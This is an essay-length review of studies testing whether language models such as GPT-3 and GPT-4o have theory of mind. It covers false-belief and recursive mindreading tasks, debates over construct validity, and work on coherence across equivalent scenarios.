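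To check for contamination, the researchers gave GPT-3 fragments of items from four of the existing tests and prompted it to continue them, with and without a note naming their source. If GPT-3 had memorised the items, its continuations should have been closer to the original wording with the note. They were not, and none was a near-exact match. This method can detect copied items, but not whether GPT-3's training data included commentary on the Hemingway story. The researchers had excluded people who already knew the story, but they could not rule out prior exposure for GPT-3.

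The study of recursive mindreading examined one of the six tasks more closely. It used four stories with chains of up to seven mental states, such as Megan knowing that Stephen knows that Elaine knows something about Bernard. Control questions had equally long chains about other things, such as who is related to whom. In both cases, people and GPT-3 chose which of two continuations fitted the story.

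On chains of one to four mental states, GPT-3 scored 86% and people 87%. With five or more, GPT-3 was no longer reliably better than chance, while people stayed above chance up to seven. GPT-3 still got more than 80% of the control questions right at seven, so the length of the chain alone can't explain the drop.

With only 16 observations of GPT-3 at each level, the exact point at which it began to fail is uncertain. The model also dates from 2022, so its limit is weak evidence about current models. As in the false-belief study, tuning made a large difference. The tuned version of davinci scored 73%, while the untuned version scored 65%, barely more than the 63% of a far smaller model.

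People were only slightly more likely to correctly answer the questions that were easier for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.14. They also still scored above chance at every level after the researchers accounted for GPT-3's predictions. Jones and colleagues infer from this that GPT-3 reached its answers differently from people, even on the shorter chains where the two scored about the same.

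## What a passing score means, according to Trott

A good score therefore doesn't settle how a model reached its answers. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Critics questioned the false-belief task's validity long before anyone gave it to a language model. They thought it was too narrow, because it ignores emotions and intentions, and too broad, because a child also needs attention and self-control to pass it.

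Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* that a model's success poses a dilemma, because either the model has some ability to reason about beliefs or something without that ability can pass the test. The second option creates a problem because psychologists have cited success on false-belief tasks as evidence that infants and great apes represent beliefs. Anyone who rejects this evidence for GPT-3 needs a reason to keep accepting it for infants and apes. The 2023 revision of the paper describes three ways to respond.

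### Three readings of a pass

The duck test is named after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. On this view, researchers should ascribe an ability to anything that shows the relevant behaviour. GPT-3 would then have a weaker form of theory of mind than people have, and larger models might come closer to the human form.

People who accept this have to take language models more seriously as social agents. They also have to give up the idea that reasoning about beliefs requires innate knowledge or social experience, at least for a learner with as much text as GPT-3 had. In March 2025, Trott warned in *The Counterfactual* that proxies for a capability may not map linearly onto the capability, so GPT-3's score of 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, doesn't mean that it had nine tenths of the human ability.

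A duck tester can also be fooled. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its forehead, that counts as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

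Axiomatic rejection is the view that a language model cannot reason about beliefs, whatever its test results. The usual reasons are that it has no body, agency or social life, and that nothing connects its words to the world. On this view, a pass can only mean that the test is flawed. The model may have used an unnoticed cue in the stories, as the horse Clever Hans used cues from the people around him. Trott and colleagues compare this reasoning to a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon showed apparent activity, which exposed a problem in how people were analysing brain scans.

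The salmon study could discredit its method because everyone already agreed that the fish wasn't thinking. There is no such agreement about language models, so a model's success can't discredit the test. No behaviour could ever count against axiomatic rejection, which also casts doubt on decades of research that used the task with children. But researchers can suspect a Clever Hans effect without accepting the axiom. They can look for the cue and remove it, as Trott's team tried to do by mentioning both locations equally often.

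The remaining option is to trust the test for people but not for models, which Trott and colleagues call differential construct validity. A test can work for some test-takers and not others. For example, asking people to recite a list of 20 words measures their memory, unless they are reading from the list. Samadi (2025) similarly argues that designers calibrated psychological tests on people, so it is an "ontological error" to read a model's score as a measure of the same trait without first checking that the test works for models.

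Trott and colleagues attribute roughly this view to Ullman, who wrote that one could deny theory of mind to language models and still consider the tests valid for people. His reason was that people judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. Trott and colleagues present the view as combining two claims, that models are incapable of theory of mind in principle and that the test is still valid for people. Ullman's argument doesn't need the first claim. He began with a strong presumption against the models, then used his altered stories as evidence that they reached their answers differently from people. This version is much stronger because evidence about how models work could prove it wrong.

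Judging a model by its inner processes requires deciding which processes matter and how closely they must resemble ours. A loose standard might credit too many things with minds, while a very strict one might exclude a mind just because it works differently from a human one. Researchers might also find that people and models use the same process, but that it is too simple to count as belief reasoning in either. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses "submentalizing" for general-purpose processes that can produce what looks like mindreading.

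### Where Trott stands

Trott and his co-authors endorse none of these views. They find persuasive arguments on all sides and think that neither their results nor Kosinski's can settle the matter. Trott is less neutral when writing alone. In a March 2023 newsletter post, *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, he writes that he is "on record" as a "duck tester" and has to "accept the baggage of that view" (Trott, 2023).

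Trott makes the remark while discussing screenshots of ChatGPT conversations, which people were sharing as proof that the model was brilliant or incompetent. Because he judges by behaviour, he can't simply dismiss the screenshots and has to explain how much a particular piece of behaviour proves. He thinks a single conversation proves very little either way.

The post and the paper are compatible. Five people wrote the paper, while the post gives only Trott's leaning. Someone can also accept the duck test, which is a view about what kind of evidence counts, and still think 12 stories are too few. Even in the post, Trott allows that GPT-3's result might either show the beginnings of theory of mind or discredit the test.

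Trott and colleagues also lean further towards the duck test than their stated neutrality suggests. Soon after declining to choose, they write that if models behave as if they attribute beliefs in many varied experiments, it makes sense to credit the models with the ability, as long as we would do the same for people. This is a duck test with a high standard of evidence. Nobody who accepts axiomatic rejection could agree to it, and someone who cares mainly about inner processes might not either.

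In the March post, Trott also says that researchers studying language models should state exactly which capability they are looking for, justify their choice of test, and limit their claims to what the results support. He adds that "you can't escape construct validity", because these questions will come up whether or not researchers address them.

Much of the field doesn't meet these demands. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and concluded that very few test capabilities rigorously. Kosinski's February 2023 paper fell short too, because he drew a conclusion about theory of mind in general from stories in which the character was always mistaken.

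Trott's own study does better. He and his colleagues name belief attribution as their target, acknowledge the criticisms of the false-belief task and keep their conclusion narrow. Their weakest point is their justification for the test, which they chose largely because psychologists use it widely and can present it entirely in writing. Neither reason shows that it works on a language model.

### Borrowing from research on animals

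Researchers who study animal minds have long faced nearly the same problem. Suppose a chimpanzee takes food only when a rival's eyes are closed. It may understand that the rival can't see the food, or it may just have learned that it can eat safely when the rival's eyes are closed. The philosopher Marta Halina pointed out in 2015 that even an animal that does understand other minds has to rely on visible cues, which makes the two explanations very hard to tell apart.

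Her solution is to run many experiments with different cues. A rival might have its eyes closed, sit behind a screen or turn its head away. These situations look different, but in all of them the rival can't see the food. If the chimpanzee treats them alike, that is evidence it groups them by what the rival can see. Researchers still argue about apes, so Trott and colleagues expect the question to be hard to settle for language models too. They nevertheless consider this approach the most promising.

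In a false-belief story, a character could fail to see someone move the wine because he is asleep, blindfolded or facing the wrong way. In Trott's 12 stories he is always away, so the study doesn't vary this cue, although it recommends doing so. The altered stories add some variety. The models that de Haan's team tested did well when one character told the other about the move but badly when the containers were transparent. A model that reliably worked out what characters know should arguably handle both.

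Passing tests with varied cues is also weaker evidence of theory of mind in a language model than in a chimpanzee. Unlike a chimpanzee, a model has probably read thousands of stories about people who were asleep or blindfolded, and it might have learned the usual outcome of each kind separately. The most informative stories would use cues that writers rarely connect with ignorance.

Another problem is that different theory-of-mind tests often disagree. Tests of the same supposed ability should agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity. GPT-3 did about as well as people on some of the EPITOME tasks and no better than chance on others, and in a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, the team calls the results of such wider testing mixed. This unevenness may not count against GPT-3, because people who do well on one test do not reliably do well on another either.

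People who understand the feelings in the Hemingway story do tend to be better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. But scores on the different tests generally agree poorly, and some of the tests don't reliably predict how people behave in social settings either. Theory of mind may therefore be a loose collection of skills, in which case asking whether a model has it may be like asking whether someone is good at sport.

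Halina's examples all concern one mental state, that of not seeing, whereas the EPITOME tasks range from beliefs to indirect requests. This is less of a problem for her strategy than it first appears, because researchers can still vary the cues for one skill at a time. Trott and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claims to beliefs.

### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman doubt that collecting more tests is the best way forward. They think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people about what others think, or using the same computation to reach those answers. A stricter version of the second meaning requires the computation to be a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which can also be used to infer someone's beliefs and desires from their actions.

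Most evidence in favour of the models concerns their answers, while most evidence against them comes from altered stories, which researchers design to reveal a different computation, so both sides could be right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers should focus on the computation. They compare listing every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible to listing every multiplication problem.

They would instead start with a hypothesis about the computation and design tests for it. In one benchmark they recommend, a model might learn from scenes in which a character crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a character who can go through a hole in a barrier or around it. A model that has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort should predict the shorter route in both cases.

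This is closer to Trott's approach than it sounds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that any test has to measure behaviour, and Halina uses behaviour to infer how an animal groups situations. The two approaches would really differ only on a system that passed every test in a way unlike ours. A duck tester would credit it with theory of mind, while someone looking for the human computation would not. The second standard is hard to apply now because psychologists disagree about what that computation is. Some think people use a theory, while others think people imagine themselves in someone else's place or read mental states directly from what they observe.

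Some shortcuts are easier to rule out. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom while she is out. A model might correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Trott compares a model's predictions when a character saw the move and when the character didn't. A general preference for kitchens would raise the probability of "kitchen" in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between them.

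### GPT-4o in two equivalent worlds

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a theory of other minds without requiring it to be a human one. They reasoned that a system with such a theory should apply it consistently across situations and be able to use it both to predict actions and to explain them.

In their first scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They tried all 243 combinations. Jason has reason to walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes, so always choosing the box would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o didn't always choose the box, and a model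 of human reasoning fitted its answers better than any of the simpler rules the researchers tried.

The second scenario has the same logic but takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is action, romance or both. Of the models tested, the human model again fitted GPT-4o's answers best, but less closely than before. GPT-4o's predictions in the two scenarios had a correlation of only 0.48, and its inferences of mental states from actions had correlations of 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. Muchovej and colleagues call this failing an equivalent task, which is a strong description given that the human model still fitted best.

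They also checked whether GPT-4o's explanations agreed with its predictions. If it infers that Jason walked to the basket because he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples will walk to the basket. A model with strange ideas about people would pass if those ideas were consistent, so this is a fairer test for a nonhuman mind than comparing its answers with people's.

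Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) give figures for the film scenario in an earlier, shorter version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. The mental states GPT-4o inferred led back to the right action 81% to 89% of the time. They also used a stricter measure based on Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely an action is under each belief by how likely that belief was in the first place. This gives the inferences GPT-4o should have made if it was reasoning backwards from its own predictions. Its actual inferences correlated with these at 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

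The result for beliefs is striking, but the more generous measure is less damaging than the researchers suggest. In 2026 they treated anything short of near-perfect agreement as a failure. But one in six of the belief questions is about an action that has no good explanation. For example, someone who likes both kinds of film has no reason to wait 90 minutes, whatever he believes is showing. If the researchers scored all the questions, a perfect human-like reasoner would reach only 83%, and GPT-4o scored 81%.

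The wording may also have made the two scenarios less equivalent than they look. In the prompts from the 2025 version, the researchers asked which container a character "would" take fruit from, but which screening he "should" go to. They had also told GPT-4o which films were really showing, so a helpful answer to the second question might go by the facts rather than his beliefs. Consistent with this, a rule that leaves out beliefs was the second-best match for GPT-4o's answers in the film scenario. The researchers don't report how people answer in either version, and people may not treat a long wait like a short walk.

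The study shows that one older model could seem human in one setting even though its answers didn't carry over reliably to another. This finding, which the researchers reached from behaviour alone, supports Trott's demand for varied tests. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning in writing first. They acknowledge testing only one model, but they expect others to do similarly and conclude that "current" models lack unified principles about minds. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

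GPT-4o is also a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), which Trott co-wrote, argues that such models are generally poorly suited to reliable scientific inference because companies restrict information about how they build and run them. In their 2026 study of open models, Trott and colleagues again leave the validity of the false-belief task unresolved. They suggest testing a wider range of situations and looking inside the models to see whether the same circuits, or groups of components, are at work in every situation.

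Finding such a circuit in one model wouldn't show that others have it. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes comparing circuits by what they do, when they appear in training and where they are in the model, among other things. He tried this on attention heads that attend mostly to the previous word. In four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random starting points, these heads appeared at similar stages of training, though earlier in the larger models. He chose them because they were simple enough to find in almost any model, which is unlikely to be true of whatever a model uses to track beliefs.
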